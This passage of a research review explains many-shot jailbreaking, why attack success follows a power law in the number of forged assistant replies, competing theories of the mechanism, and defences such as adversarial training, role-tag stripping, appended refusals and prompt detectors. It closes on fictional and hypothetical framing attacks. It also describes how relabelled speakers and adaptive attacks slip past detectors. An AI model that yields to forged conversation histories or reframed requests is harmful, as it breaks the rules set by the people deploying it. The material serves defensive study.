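A hypothetical example with *K* = 0, *C* = 10 and α = 0.5 shows how differently the two behave. With 4 shots, the negative log-likelihood is 10/√4 = 5, so the probability is about 0.7%. With 256 shots, it is 10/√256 = 0.625, so the probability is about 54%. The table also shows the effect of doubling *C* or halving α.

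| Shots | *C* = 10, α = 0.5 | *C* = 20, α = 0.5 | *C* = 10, α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.7% | 0.005% | 0.09% |
| 16 | 8% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 64 | 29% | 8% | 3% |
| 256 | 54% | 29% | 8% |
| 1,024 | 73% | 54% | 17% |
| 65,536 | 96% | 92% | 54% |

Doubling *C* multiplies the number of shots needed to reach 54% by 4, from 256 to 1,024. Halving α raises it from 256 to 65,536. Ordinary safety training mostly raised *C* in these experiments. A defence that only raises *C* means the attacker needs a longer prompt, but it doesn't stop the attack.

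Real measurements rarely convert into success rates this neatly. The calculation suits one-word answers, such as those to the personality questions. For a long answer, the measure adds up the improbability of every token in one particular text, and on the harmful requests it stayed in the hundreds. The probability of that exact text was therefore close to zero, yet the attack often succeeded because a model can comply in many different wordings. Even with one-word answers, converting the average measure back into a probability gives a geometric mean, which can be well below the average success rate.

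The law also breaks down at the extremes. At zero shots the formula gives infinity, so Anil and colleagues tried a version that levels off at the start:

$$C\left(1 + \frac{n}{n_c}\right)^{-\alpha} + K$$

The extra constant *n*<sub>c</sub> marks roughly where the curve begins to fall. This version fit the personality results well even at small *n*, though an extra parameter makes a good fit easier. In Chen and colleagues' tests with 32 to 256 shots, the success rate on Llama 3.1 8B peaked at 64, whereas the power law predicts that it would keep rising.

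#### Larger models

Anil and colleagues also attacked models of different sizes from the Claude 2.0 family. The larger models tended to have larger exponents, so they learned faster from the shots and needed fewer of them. In the invented case, raising α from 0.5 to 1 would cut the number of shots needed for a 54% probability from 256 to 16. The skill that helps a model follow a user's examples also makes it easier to attack.

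This pattern may not hold for every task. In an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters, the exponent was the same at every size on two harmless tests, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and GSM8K (school mathematics), and size changed only the floor of the curve. The formula behind that finding did not fit the personality questions. Whatever advantage size gives the attacker, it does not alone determine how vulnerable a finished product is, as the low rates on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro suggest.

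### The same curve in harmless tasks

If many-shot jailbreaking is ordinary in-context learning, harmless tasks should show the same kind of curve. Anil and colleagues checked this on six question-answering tests, including trivia, logic and common sense, and found power laws in all of them. They used the base model for Anthropic's Claude 2.0, before its training as an assistant.

A shared curve does not prove a shared mechanism, since many unrelated processes produce power laws and several other formulas look similar over a few hundred examples. But models demonstrably learn from examples in a prompt, and the attack consists of such examples, so the burden of proof lies with anyone who proposes a separate mechanism. If the same mechanism underlies both the attack and ordinary learning from examples, as Anil and colleagues suspect, then removing a model's ability to learn harmful patterns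 from a prompt may also damage its ability to learn harmless ones, such as the parent's colour code.

This places the attack within a familiar phenomenon but leaves open why in-context learning works as it does.

### Working out which assistant is speaking

One explanation is that the forged replies act as evidence of what kind of speaker the assistant is. A model's training text contains both discreet and indiscreet speakers, and inferring which kind is talking helps the model predict what comes next. Safety training makes an indiscreet assistant unlikely at first, but each forged reply that gives away a spoiler makes one more likely.

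Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic for updating a belief on evidence. Let *c* be an assistant that reveals endings and *c*′ one that does not, and let each spoiler be *r* times as likely to come from *c*. After *n* spoilers in the prompt *x*,

$$\frac{P(c \mid x)}{P(c' \mid x)} = \frac{P(c)}{P(c')} \times r^{\,n}$$

Suppose the odds start at 1 to 1,000 and *r* is 2. Ten spoilers bring the odds to roughly even, and twenty bring them to about 1,000 to 1. The model's behaviour should therefore barely change at first, then flip quickly and level off.

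In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) found this S-shaped curve in Llama 3.1 8B, using up to 128 shots and personality questions like those in the original study. They also tested the idea by adding a fixed vector to the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, to push it towards or away from a given character. If this works like a change in the starting odds, it should move the flip to an earlier or later shot without changing the shape of the curve. It did, and the flip points their formula predicted had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual ones.

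This is good evidence that a "belief" about the speaker is a useful way to describe these models. However, the simple version of Bayes' rule does not fit. It makes the logarithm of the odds rise by the same amount with every shot, while earlier measurements show that later shots count for less. Bigelow and colleagues therefore added a discount, written here as β:

$$\log \frac{P(c \mid x)}{P(c' \mid x)} = b + \gamma\, n^{\,1-\beta}$$

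The constant *b* represents the starting odds and γ the strength of the evidence. When β is zero, this is the plain Bayesian formula. They introduced the discount because of the observed power laws, so the theory does not explain why the evidence weakens, which is the feature that most needs explaining. The formula also does not reproduce Anil and colleagues' law exactly, because with enough shots it makes the negative log-likelihood fall faster than any power law would. Within the first hundred or so shots, the two may be hard to tell apart.

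The evidence is also limited. The main tests used small models and questions with only two answers, and the formula fits average behaviour better than individual results. In at least one other model, Phi-4-mini, the added vector had no clear effect.

*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) compared its own Bayesian formula with the power law and two alternatives. On seven Llama and Gemma models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the average normalised error was 0.163 for the Bayesian formula and 0.168 for the power law. Most differences between the formulas were not statistically significant. In small models trained on artificial data, the Bayesian formula was more clearly better at predicting the rest of a curve from its first 5%, with an error of 0.049 against 0.062.

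The main advantage of the Bayesian formula is that its parameters can be interpreted. When Arora and colleagues fitted it to Llama 3.1 8B before and after the training that turned it into an assistant, the starting probability of harmful behaviour was lower afterwards. With enough shots, though, the fitted probability of the harmful pattern still rose to its maximum. On this reading, training had made the harmful character less likely but had not removed it. Arora and colleagues do not conclude that language models are Bayesian learners, because formulas with no Bayesian basis fit equally well. The same caution applies to a theoretical result cited in the original many-shot study, that a long enough prompt can draw out any behaviour a model is capable of, because the proof assumes that the model performs Bayesian inference over its prompt.

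### Activation drift and implicit fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues argue instead that harmful examples in a prompt have much the same effect as fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples), except that the effect lasts only while the model processes the prompt. A developer who fine-tuned a model on harmful answers would expect it to become harmful.

Their evidence comes from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They placed 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 shots before the same harmful request, recorded the activations at the final token, and plotted them in two dimensions chosen to capture the main variation among ordinary harmful and harmless requests. With one shot, the request's point was among the harmful requests. Each increase in shots moved it closer to the harmless requests, and with 16 it was among them.

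This activation drift adds to the behavioural results by showing that something changes inside the model before it answers, but it does not show that the drift causes compliance. The plot reduces thousands of dimensions to two, and the experiment did not move the activations back to see whether refusals returned. The drift would also fit the Bayesian account, in which Bigelow and colleagues represent a belief as a direction in the activations, so a steady drift in one direction could reflect either a growing belief or something like training.

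To distinguish their explanation, Chen and colleagues rely on a mathematical derivation. It starts with ordinary fine-tuning on *N* harmful examples, which changes the model's parameters Θ by a sum:

$$\Theta_{\text{harm}} = \Theta_0 - a\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_\Theta \mathcal{L}_i$$

The loss 𝓛<sub>*i*</sub> is high when the model finds the *i*-th harmful answer improbable. Its gradient, marked ∇, gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so subtracting it makes the harmful answer more likely. The constant *a* sets the size of each step. For shots in a prompt, the derivation gives this approximate change in the activations *Z* of the final request:

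$$\Delta Z \approx -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_\Theta Z \;\nabla_\Theta \mathcal{L}_i$$

The important difference is the *N* under the step size η, which turns the sum into an average. If every shot pushes the activations by 1 unit, the sum after 256 shots is 256 units, but the average is still 1. As written, the formula doesn't explain why more shots make the attack stronger or predict the steady drift in the plots. More shots would make the average less erratic, which might help if individual shots vary a lot, but that is a much weaker claim.

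Dropping the division by *N*, or letting η grow with *N*, would restore the growth, but Chen and colleagues do not argue for either change. They do give a separate formula in which the model's effective parameters shift a little with each token of the prompt, so the shifts can accumulate. But they do not show that the shifts from successive harmful shots point the same way or match the gradients of harmful fine-tuning. A simple sum of equal shifts would also grow linearly, so it would not by itself explain why each extra shot adds less than the one before.

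A deeper problem with the averaged formula is that it assumes prompting is equivalent to fine-tuning. It defines the activations after the shots as those of a model that has taken a training step on them, so the derivation does not establish the equivalence. The implicit fine-tuning explanation may still turn out to be right, but at present it is an analogy that fits the drift.

#### How an average can still grow stronger

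An attack that works by averaging over shots can still grow stronger as shots are added. Anil and colleagues describe a simplified model of in-context learning that also averages but includes a reason for this growth. These language models are transformers, in which components called attention heads gather information from earlier tokens and divide a fixed amount of weight among them. Some of that weight goes to the token that marks the start of the text, which carries no information about the shots.

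If the start token receives as much weight as four shots, then *n* shots together receive *n*/(*n* + 4) of the total: 20% with one shot, 50% with four and 98% with 256. As the prompt grows, each shot matters less, but the start token's share falls towards zero and the model's behaviour approaches a limit. The remaining distance to that limit shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*n*, a power law with an exponent of 1. Random differences between shots average out in longer prompts, which leads to the same exponent.

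The simplified model therefore explains why more shots help and why each one adds less. It cannot be the whole explanation, because its exponent is normally 1 regardless of model size, while the measured exponents differed between larger and smaller versions of Claude 2.0. Anil and colleagues left the search for this mechanism in real models to future work.

### Role confusion

The attacker wrote the forged replies, so a model that could reliably recognize its own earlier replies could disregard them. Research on role confusion by Ye and colleagues suggests why models may not do so. They found that a model identifies the speaker from a passage's style as well as from the markers that assign the passage to a role, and that style can override the markers.

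They measured this with probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations. They placed the same passages of ordinary web text inside the markers for different roles, including the private reasoning that some models write before answering. They then trained the probes to tell which markers had been used. Because the passages were identical, the probes could learn only the markers' effect on the activations.

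In a conversation about gardening, a probe rated the model's reasoning as 85% likely, on average, to be reasoning. The figure was 83% with all the markers removed and 85% with the whole conversation inside user markers. The writing style had produced the same internal signal as the official marker. In a larger test on four models and 200 conversations, text written like a user's message still scored between 76% and 88% as user text when the markers labelled it as tool output.

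The confusion also affected behaviour. Ye and colleagues put imitation reasoning into users' messages, then rephrased it to remove the characteristic style while keeping the argument. This reduced the attack success rate from 61% to 10%. They also sorted 1,000 attempts to hijack an agent through a web page by how strongly the probe registered the hidden command as user text. The success rate rose from 2% in the lowest-scoring group to 70% in the highest. The probe's score was available before the model generated any text.

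*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) later found a less clear signal when it trained similar probes on a Qwen and a Gemma model and compared attacks with harmless prompts built from matching templates. AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The experiment looked at text in users' messages that resembled system instructions, so it does not directly contradict the earlier results, but it suggests that some of what a role probe detects may come from an attack's format.

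Neither study tested many-shot prompts, and Ye and colleagues leave open whether role confusion explains attacks beyond the ones they tried. The closest evidence comes from the original many-shot study, in which Anil and colleagues changed the labels that showed who was speaking. They swapped the labels, translated them or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer". On the insult test, these changes shifted the intercept of the power law but left its slope much the same.

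They also examined the model's activations on conversations with meaningless speaker labels, such as "banana" for the user and "orange" for the assistant. Over the first few exchanges, the activations at these labels came to resemble those at the usual ones. The model had inferred from the conversation itself which speaker was which. This fits Ye and colleagues' claim that official markers are only one of the cues to a speaker's role.

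Unfamiliar labels appeared to make the attack more effective, which is harder to explain. If forged replies work because they look like the assistant's own, such labels should weaken the attack, at least at first. Anil and colleagues suggest that safety training had concentrated on the standard format, so the model was less resistant to the attack in an unfamiliar one. Both effects could be present, with the gap in safety training outweighing whatever the forged replies lose by looking less like the assistant's own.

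Role confusion may therefore plausibly affect where the curve starts, but it is unlikely to be what makes the curve fall. The base model showed power laws on harmless tasks before it was trained to act as an assistant. A model can also learn a rule from the parent's list of films, which is part of the user's own message and involves no forged speaker.

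## Defences against many-shot jailbreaks

Defences can be compared by how they change the power law. Raising the intercept only forces the attacker to write a longer prompt, while flattening the slope until the exponent is near zero makes extra shots useless.

How much longer the prompt has to be depends on the exponent α. If a defence multiplies the constant *C* by *m*, and the floor *K* is zero, the number of shots needed for the same effect rises from *n* to

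$$n' = n \times m^{1/\alpha}$$

Doubling *C* multiplies the number of shots needed by only 4 when α is 0.5, but by 1,024 when α is 0.1. At the lower α, an attack that needed 256 shots would need about 262,000, or tens of millions of tokens. Anil and colleagues acknowledge that a higher intercept may therefore be enough to protect a model with a limited context window. They doubt that the protection will last, because other changes to the prompt can lower the intercept again and reduce the number of shots just as steeply.

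The simplest defence is to shorten the context window. In the tests of harmful requests on Claude 2.0, each shot used about 340 tokens, so a limit of 4,000 tokens would have left room for about a dozen shots, and nearly all of those requests needed more. That limit might not have stopped the insults, which needed only about 8 shots. In the post announcing their work, Anil and colleagues said they would prefer a solution that lets users keep the benefits of long inputs.

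### Training on the attack

Anil and colleagues found that ordinary safety training raised the intercept but did not reduce the exponent. This was true of both supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good responses, and reinforcement learning.

They then included the attack itself in supervised training. The training prompts contained 1 to 10 shots, in every combination of harmless and harmful questions and answers, and the response to imitate was always harmless. They tested the model on prompts with up to 30 shots. Over about a billion tokens of training, the intercept rose steadily but the slope hardly changed. With this training, the streaming assistant would start out less likely to give away an ending, but each doubling of the forged spoilers would still reduce its resistance by the same proportion.

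After the training in the same experiment, adding more examples of an assistant behaving well to the prompt no longer made good behaviour more likely, presumably because the model already behaved well by default. Examples of bad behaviour still influenced the model almost as much as before the training.

Reinforcement learning on attack prompts gave much the same result. Anil and colleagues trained a smaller version of Claude 2.0 with many-shot attacks of up to 10 shots in place of the usual harmlessness prompts, penalising harmful responses. The intercept rose but the exponent stayed the same, even when attacks made up as much as half of the training prompts. A higher floor *K* would have capped the attack, but *K* did not change much either.

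Anil and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning "merely delayed the jailbreak". Their results support this, but the experiments covered only one developer's models and short training prompts, so a different kind of training could do better.

### Stripping role tags and training on longer attacks

A later experiment did flatten the slope. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, worked with Llama 3.1 8B and combined a change to the input with a new training set. (Panickssery was also part of the original many-shot team.)

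A company that hosts a model can delete role tags, the special markers that separate the user's text from the assistant's, from a user's message. The forged replies then no longer carry the official tags, and the attacker has to make up substitutes. Ackerman and Panickssery simulated these substitutes by giving the forged speakers random but plausible-looking tags.

The training set had about 4,000 examples. Some were attacks of 8 to 65 shots that ended with a proper refusal or a polite answer. Half of these attacks used real tags and half used made-up ones. The rest of the set was normal conversations and a few number puzzles, included to preserve the model's ability to learn from examples.

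The table gives the percentage of responses that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of two judge models, rated as appropriate. The attacks had 48 shots, except in the third set, where they had 28.

| Test set | Untrained, real tags | Untrained, made-up tags | Trained, real tags | Trained, made-up tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, set 1 | 56 | 99 | 98 | 98 |
| Harmful requests, set 2 | 71 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
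| Harmful requests, set 3 | 79 | 100 | 96 | 100 |
| Insults | 4 | 27 | 100 | 99 |

Stripping the tags was almost enough by itself to defend against the harmful requests, but not the insults. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier tests on Claude 2.0, in which unfamiliar labels seemed to make the attack stronger. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that Llama 3.1 8B is too weak to work out which made-up tag belongs to which speaker. Claude 2.0 worked this out within a few exchanges. Stripping tags takes little effort and is probably worth doing, but it may protect small models much better than large ones.

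Training protected the model in all four sets, including the second and third, whose requests came from sources outside the training data. In the first set, the slope shrank but stayed negative. In the other three sets, it went to zero or became slightly positive, so extra shots no longer helped the attacker.

Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that attacks from the first set would start working again at about 256 shots, or 32,000 tokens. They treat this as safely out of reach because they give the model's context window as 8,192 tokens, which was Llama 3's limit. Llama 3.1 accepts about 128,000 tokens, so a prompt that long would fit.

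However, the estimate is fragile because it assumes that jailbreaks begin when the negative log-likelihood per token falls to about 1.0. The untrained model facing made-up tags was already slightly below that level, yet 99% of its responses were still appropriate. If that lower level is the threshold instead, the same line reaches it only after more than 10,000 shots. Tests with longer prompts, which this model could have handled, would give a much better answer than either projection.

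#### Why the two studies disagree

Ackerman and Panickssery credit the examples with made-up tags. Without them, they report, the trained model did not generalise beyond its training set.

The length of the training prompts may matter just as much. Anil and colleagues trained on at most 10 shots and tested on up to 30, so their test measured whether resistance carries over to attacks longer than any in training. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on harmful requests with up to 49 shots and tested on up to 48. Their flat slope shows that a model can learn to ignore the pattern at familiar lengths, but they didn't test whether the slope stays flat at longer ones, such as 200 shots.

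The two results are therefore compatible. If a model resists attacks only up to the length of the prompts it was trained on, its developer would have to train on attacks that fill the whole context window, which becomes expensive as windows grow. Ackerman and Panickssery propose training on longer attacks if the slope reappears, but they did not try it. Their experiment still gives more reason for optimism about training than the earlier ones, because only theirs changed the exponent.

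#### What the training cost

A model could resist many-shot attacks by refusing more requests of every kind or by ignoring all examples, so Ackerman and Panickssery checked for both. To measure over-refusal, they used 200 harmless requests from OR-Bench that look harmful and that models often refuse. The trained model refused fewer of these than the original did, and it refused harmful requests at least as often.

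The test of harmless in-context learning was a puzzle with up to 64 examples. Each example gave a string of 16 ones and zeros, followed by the same string written with the words "odds" and "evens", with no explanation. The trained model did as well as the original at every number of examples tested. This result is reassuring, but the test was not very demanding, since the training set also contained puzzles about sequences of numbers.

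On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, the average score fell from 7.85 to 7.73, a difference well within chance. The change was real in longer, ordinary conversations, where judge models preferred the original model's replies 52% to 59% of the time and the trained model's 18% to 23%. The trained model had lost some of the explanatory style that people tend to like. Its replies were still appropriate when judged one at a time, and Ackerman and Panickssery expect that more varied training conversations would fix the style.

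They also tried adding vectors to the model's activations to help it distinguish its own words from the user's. Small additions had no effect, and larger ones disrupted normal use of the prompt along with the attack. We would expect this if the model learns from harmful and harmless examples through the same mechanism, as Anil and colleagues suspect. But training succeeded where the vectors failed, so the two kinds of learning must be partly separable.

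### Adding text to the prompt

A company that uses someone else's model usually can't retrain it, but it can add its own text to each prompt. Anil and colleagues tested two versions of this on Claude 2.0. In one, they placed 20 questions answered with refusals before the attack. Against a 205-shot attack, this cut the success rate only from 61% to 54%. The forged replies outnumbered the refusals by about ten to one, and Anil and colleagues considered it impractical to keep adding refusals to match longer attacks.

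In the other version, they added a paragraph before the prompt to warn the model that it might be facing a trick, and a sentence after the prompt reminding it to reply only if doing so fits its principles. The attack's success rate fell to 2% and stayed low at every length from 8 to 205 shots. They did not measure how the warnings affected the model's usefulness.

The paper's main text attributes these figures to requests about deception, while an appendix describes 256 questions from all the harm categories. The appendix is probably right, because the average success rate without a defence at 205 shots was 59% across the four categories, close to the 61% baseline, but 73% for deception alone.

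#### SafeEnd

Chen and colleagues found that a single refusal can be enough to counter a many-shot attack if it comes last in the prompt. Their defence, SafeEnd, appends the same short example to every prompt, directly after the user's request. The example is a question about getting round security checks, followed by a two-sentence refusal. The table gives the percentage of many-shot attacks that succeeded in their main tests, which they say used 32 shots.

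| Model | HarmBench, no defence | HarmBench, SafeEnd | AdvBench, no defence | AdvBench, SafeEnd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5 | 4.2 | 74.8 | 4.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39.5 | 3.5 | 43.5 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o | 10.2 | 4.5 | 10.1 | 4.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5 | 4.2 | 10.2 | 4.0 |

On Llama 3.1 8B, SafeEnd lowered the attack success rate on HarmBench much further than two methods that retrain the model, which left it at 25% and 28%. Adding ten refusals to the prompt in the older way left the rate at 55%, and a perplexity filter left it at 56.5%. SafeEnd's gains on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro are smaller because those models already resisted about 90% of attacks.

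The refusal's effect depended almost entirely on its placement. On Llama 3.1 8B, the attack's success rate was 58.0% with the refusal at the start of the prompt, 42.5% in the middle of the shots and 4.2% at the end. This helps explain the earlier results on Claude 2.0, where refusals at the start had little effect but warnings on both sides had a large one. Anil and colleagues did not test the two warnings separately, but the closing one probably accounted for most of the effect.

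SafeEnd can't reverse activation drift in the way Chen and colleagues describe, with the refusal pushing the request's activations back to where they were without the shots. In models of this kind, the activations at each token depend only on that token and earlier ones, so text placed after the request cannot change the activations at the request. It can only affect what the model computes from its own position onward, including the start of the answer.

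The averaged formula also ignores order, so it doesn't explain why the same refusal lowers the success rate by 5.5 percentage points in one place and 59 in another. A simpler guess is that the model gives extra weight to the last thing it reads before answering, so SafeEnd may work even if the theory that inspired it is wrong.

The added text's effect on the power law is harder to determine, because both teams reported only success rates for these defences. With SafeEnd, the rates stayed at about 4% or lower on four models as the attack grew from 32 to 256 shots. The slope could be flat, or the intercept could be so high that the attack would start working again only at a greater length. The shots in these tests also seem to have been short. Prompts for GPT-4o averaged about 2,600 tokens with SafeEnd included, compared with nearly 70,000 for the longest attacks on Claude 2.0.

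The defence had only small side effects. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate rose from 9.0% to 9.2% and Qwen's from 19.3% to 19.7%. On OKTest, which has a similar purpose, Qwen's rate doubled, but only from 1.6% to 3.2%. Scores on mathematics, science and long-document tests fell by less than one point, and the extra text added about 0.05 seconds per answer.

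None of this shows that SafeEnd would protect the streaming service. In its example, the assistant refuses a question about security, and the tests used requests that safety training already teaches models to refuse. Models have no such training for film endings. The service would probably need its own example, in which the assistant declines to give away an ending, and would have to test whether it works.

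#### Attackers who know about the defence

Chen and colleagues tested SafeEnd against many-shot prompts and two multi-turn attacks, Crescendo and X-Teaming, which adapt to the model's replies. SafeEnd reduced the success rate of both multi-turn attacks to 0% on every model and both benchmarks, even where they had previously succeeded against GPT-4o 100% of the time. But none of the attacks tested was designed to defeat SafeEnd. Its example is always the same and is printed in the paper, so an attacker can write a prompt with it in mind. Chen and colleagues call for tests against "more adaptive adversaries".

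Anil and colleagues also tested their warnings only on standard many-shot prompts, so the 2% figure applies to attackers who don't know about the warnings.

### Detecting a forged conversation

Training, warnings and SafeEnd all change the model's answer without identifying the attack. If one of them works, the streaming service sees only a refusal. A detector classifies the prompt itself, and the service can use the result to block the request, review the account or add protective text only where it is needed.

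The most direct method is to look for a conversation inside a single message. A program can count how often labels such as "User" and "Assistant" alternate and flag the message if the count exceeds a limit. A service that stores its own chat history can also check which replies its assistant really wrote. Anil and colleagues note that ChatGPT and Claude's own website did not let users insert a fake history, so the plain form of the attack needed access through a programming interface. Developers who use such an interface often write example assistant replies themselves, so a reply the model never wrote is weak evidence of an attack.

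Counting turns also shares the main weakness of lexical matching, because the attack still works when the turns are labelled differently. Anil and colleagues warn that changing the labels could help the attack evade monitoring, but they did not build a turn counter or measure how many attacks one would catch.

A classifier that reads the whole prompt doesn't depend on labels. Used this way, Llama-Guard-2 stopped every plain many-shot prompt in Peng and colleagues' benchmark. But *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) notes that classifiers trained on toxic text are suited to detecting openly harmful content, which many jailbreaks don't contain.

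Anil and colleagues reported success with methods that classify and modify a prompt before the model receives it, and gave the fall in attack success rate from 61% to 2% as an example. In the paper, that result came from adding the warnings to every prompt in the test. It is therefore evidence for modifying prompts, but it doesn't measure how well a classifier would detect the attacks.

#### A detector that decides when to intervene

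Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026) report separate results for detection and mitigation in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*. They tested models that accept images as well as text, with up to 12 harmful examples. Their attacks also included optimised changes to the text or images, so they were not purely structural. On recent models, attack success still rose with the number of examples. In the text version, the success rate rose from 10.8% with no examples to 46.9% with 12 on GPT-5.4, and from 19.3% to 50.5% on Gemini 3.5 Flash.

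Their explanation resembles the Bayesian account of many-shot jailbreaking. The starting odds act like the intercept, and the evidence from each example acts like the slope. A company can't change the starting odds without retraining the model, so Zhang and colleagues add harmless examples as opposing evidence between the user's examples and the request. They leave the harmful examples in place because altering users' input could damage legitimate prompts that depend on it.

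Adding eight harmless examples to every prompt lowered the average score of Qwen3-VL-8B on ordinary tasks from 72.1 to 70.4. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a small detector to score each input. Low-scoring inputs go through unchanged, high-scoring ones get a refusal, and those in between have five harmless examples added. With this arrangement, the model scored 71.5 on ordinary tasks, and the success rate of image attacks fell from 57.7% to 25.6%.

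In that result, the detector let only 0.3% of the harmful image inputs through unchanged, refused 25.1% and sent the other 74.6% for extra examples. The system had already flagged nearly all the attacks that succeeded, so the weak point was how it handled flagged inputs. Refusing everything it flagged would have stopped almost all of those attacks, but users would then have received no answer whenever it flagged a harmless request by mistake.

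Zhang and colleagues also tested attackers who know about the detector. When the attack could alter images to lower the detector's score, its success rate rose back to 46.8%, undoing about two thirds of the improvement. Training the detector to withstand such changes reduced the rate only to 40.8%. SafeEnd's figures are much lower, but they don't include a test of this kind.

#### What counts as a false alarm

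Zhang and colleagues' detector missed 3.3% of harmful inputs and wrongly flagged 2.4% of harmless ones at its standard threshold. A lower threshold eliminated the misses but raised the false alarm rate to 9.1%. They measured these rates on a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless inputs, but attacks are much rarer in normal traffic. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, the standard threshold would flag roughly 250 harmless prompts for every attack it caught. A service could tolerate that if a flag only added a reminder to the model, but not if each flagged customer lost access.

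A many-shot detector raises a false alarm when it flags a prompt that the model could have answered without breaking any rule. A customer might paste in forty messages from an old support chat to show that someone promised her a refund. A film student might paste in a screenplay, with its long series of alternating speakers, and ask for help with the next scene. The parent's list of films and colours, if extended to 200 titles, would have the same form as an attack, and the parent wants the model to follow the pattern.

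The hardest case might come from the service's own staff. Suppose a moderator gives the assistant 200 customer reviews, each labelled "spoiler" or "no spoiler", and asks it to label one more. A turn counter could flag the many examples and a content filter could flag the dozens of film endings, even though the correct answer is just one of the two labels. If the final request were for a film's ending instead, nearly the same prompt would be an attempt to break the rule against spoilers. A good detector has to evaluate the final request together with the examples before it.

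The published checks barely cover prompts like these. OR-Bench, XSTest and OKTest consist of single requests, and the puzzle with ones and zeros has many examples, but none that a filter could mistake for harmful content. A better test would use long sets of legitimate examples about sensitive material, such as the moderator's reviews, and count how often each defence leads to a refusal or a wrong label.

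## Hypothetical and fictional framings and how they are detected

Hypothetical framing keeps the goal of a request fixed and changes only its setting or pretext. For example, a customer who wants to know how a film ends may need only one sentence that turns the question into a story, rather than hundreds of forged replies. Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues call such prompts goal-preserving framing attacks in *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026).

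The letter from the heroine to her sister is a fictional framing, and the essay on the film's themes is a scholarly one. With a hypothetical framing, a user might ask what the assistant would say if the service had no rule about endings. A user could also set the request in another time by asking for an encyclopedia entry from 2090, when everyone has seen the film. A full answer to any of these requests would reveal the ending.

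The term "framing" comes from research on how people make choices. In a standard example, people respond differently to "90% survival" and "10% mortality", although both describe the same fact. Framings in prompts usually change the content requested as well as the wording. For example, a letter to a sister is a different piece of writing from a plot summary, and it may reveal less information.

### When a framing changes the request

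Suppose a customer asks for a story about two strangers who meet at the film's premiere and fall in love. This framing changes what the customer is asking for, because the story can mention the film without revealing its ending. If the customer instead asks for a story in which the strangers go through the last scene shot by shot, the answer still contains the forbidden content, and anyone can read the ending by skipping the romance.

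A practical test is to remove the characters, dialogue and disclaimers from the answer and check whether what remains would break the rule. Calling the text fictional does not change what a reader can do with it.

The test works fairly well for a novelist whose plot includes a poisoning. Readers have to believe that the poisoner knows what she is doing, but her manner, her nerves and the consequences can convey that without a substance and a dose. An assistant can write the chapter without those details. If the novelist insists on the correct dose, the assistant can't check whether the novel exists, and the answer is equally dangerous either way.

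A harder case is a trainer who teaches bank staff to recognise fraudulent emails and needs realistic examples, which a fraudster could also use. The test would rule out this legitimate work because the trainer is asking for usable content. The assistant can still reduce the risk by using a fictional bank, leaving out working links and marking the warning signs in the text.

For a historian's questions, the distinction is between describing events and giving procedures. Who joined a cult, what its leaders promised and why people stayed are ordinary history, but a method that would still work today is an instruction, even in the past tense. Most historical questions don't come close to asking for such a method, so a detector that reacts to dangerous subjects would mostly interrupt harmless work.

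### A model of the decision

Farzam and colleagues describe the choice between complying and refusing with a simple formula. The goal determines a task *T*, which has benefits *r*<sub>T</sub> and penalties *b*<sub>T</sub> under several considerations. The framing *F* sets a weight ω(*F*) for each consideration. The score of a prompt *X* is the weighted sum of the net benefits, and the language model complies if the score exceeds a threshold *U*:

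$$\Pi(X) = \omega(F)^{\top}(r_T - b_T), \qquad \text{comply if } \Pi(X) > U$$

In this invented example, revealing the ending gains 4 points for helping the customer and 3 for creative value, and loses 8 under the rule about endings. The threshold is zero.

| Framing | Weights on help, creative value and the rule | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 1, 1, 1 | 4 + 3 − 8 = −1 | Refuse |
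| Letter from the heroine | 1, 2, 1 | 4 + 6 − 8 = 2 | Comply |
| Supposing there were no rule | 1, 1, 0.5 | 4 + 3 − 4 = 3 | Comply |
| To spoil the film for a friend | 1, 1, 1.5 | 4 + 3 − 12 = −5 | Refuse |

The benefits and penalties are the same in every row. The letter crosses the threshold because creative value has more weight in that row, and the supposition crosses it because the rule has less weight.

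This model assumes, somewhat awkwardly, that the benefits belong to the goal and the framing can only reweight them. The table therefore gives the plain question a creative value of 3, although a plain answer involves no creative writing. It would be more natural for the letter to add its own benefit, but then the framing would change the task. The model also treats the decision as all or nothing, whereas a real assistant can write the letter and leave out the ending, which is often the best response.

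There is good evidence that framing alone can turn a refusal into compliance. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, tested 100 harmful requests on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and GPT-4.1 mini. None succeeded when asked plainly, but between 49% and 86% succeeded when reframed with DeepInception, an attack that nests the request inside fictional scenes.

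The evidence for the weights is much weaker. Farzam and colleagues did not measure any language model's weights, payoffs or threshold. Anyone can choose weights to fit any decision after seeing it, so the formula can't predict decisions until someone finds a way to measure the weights.

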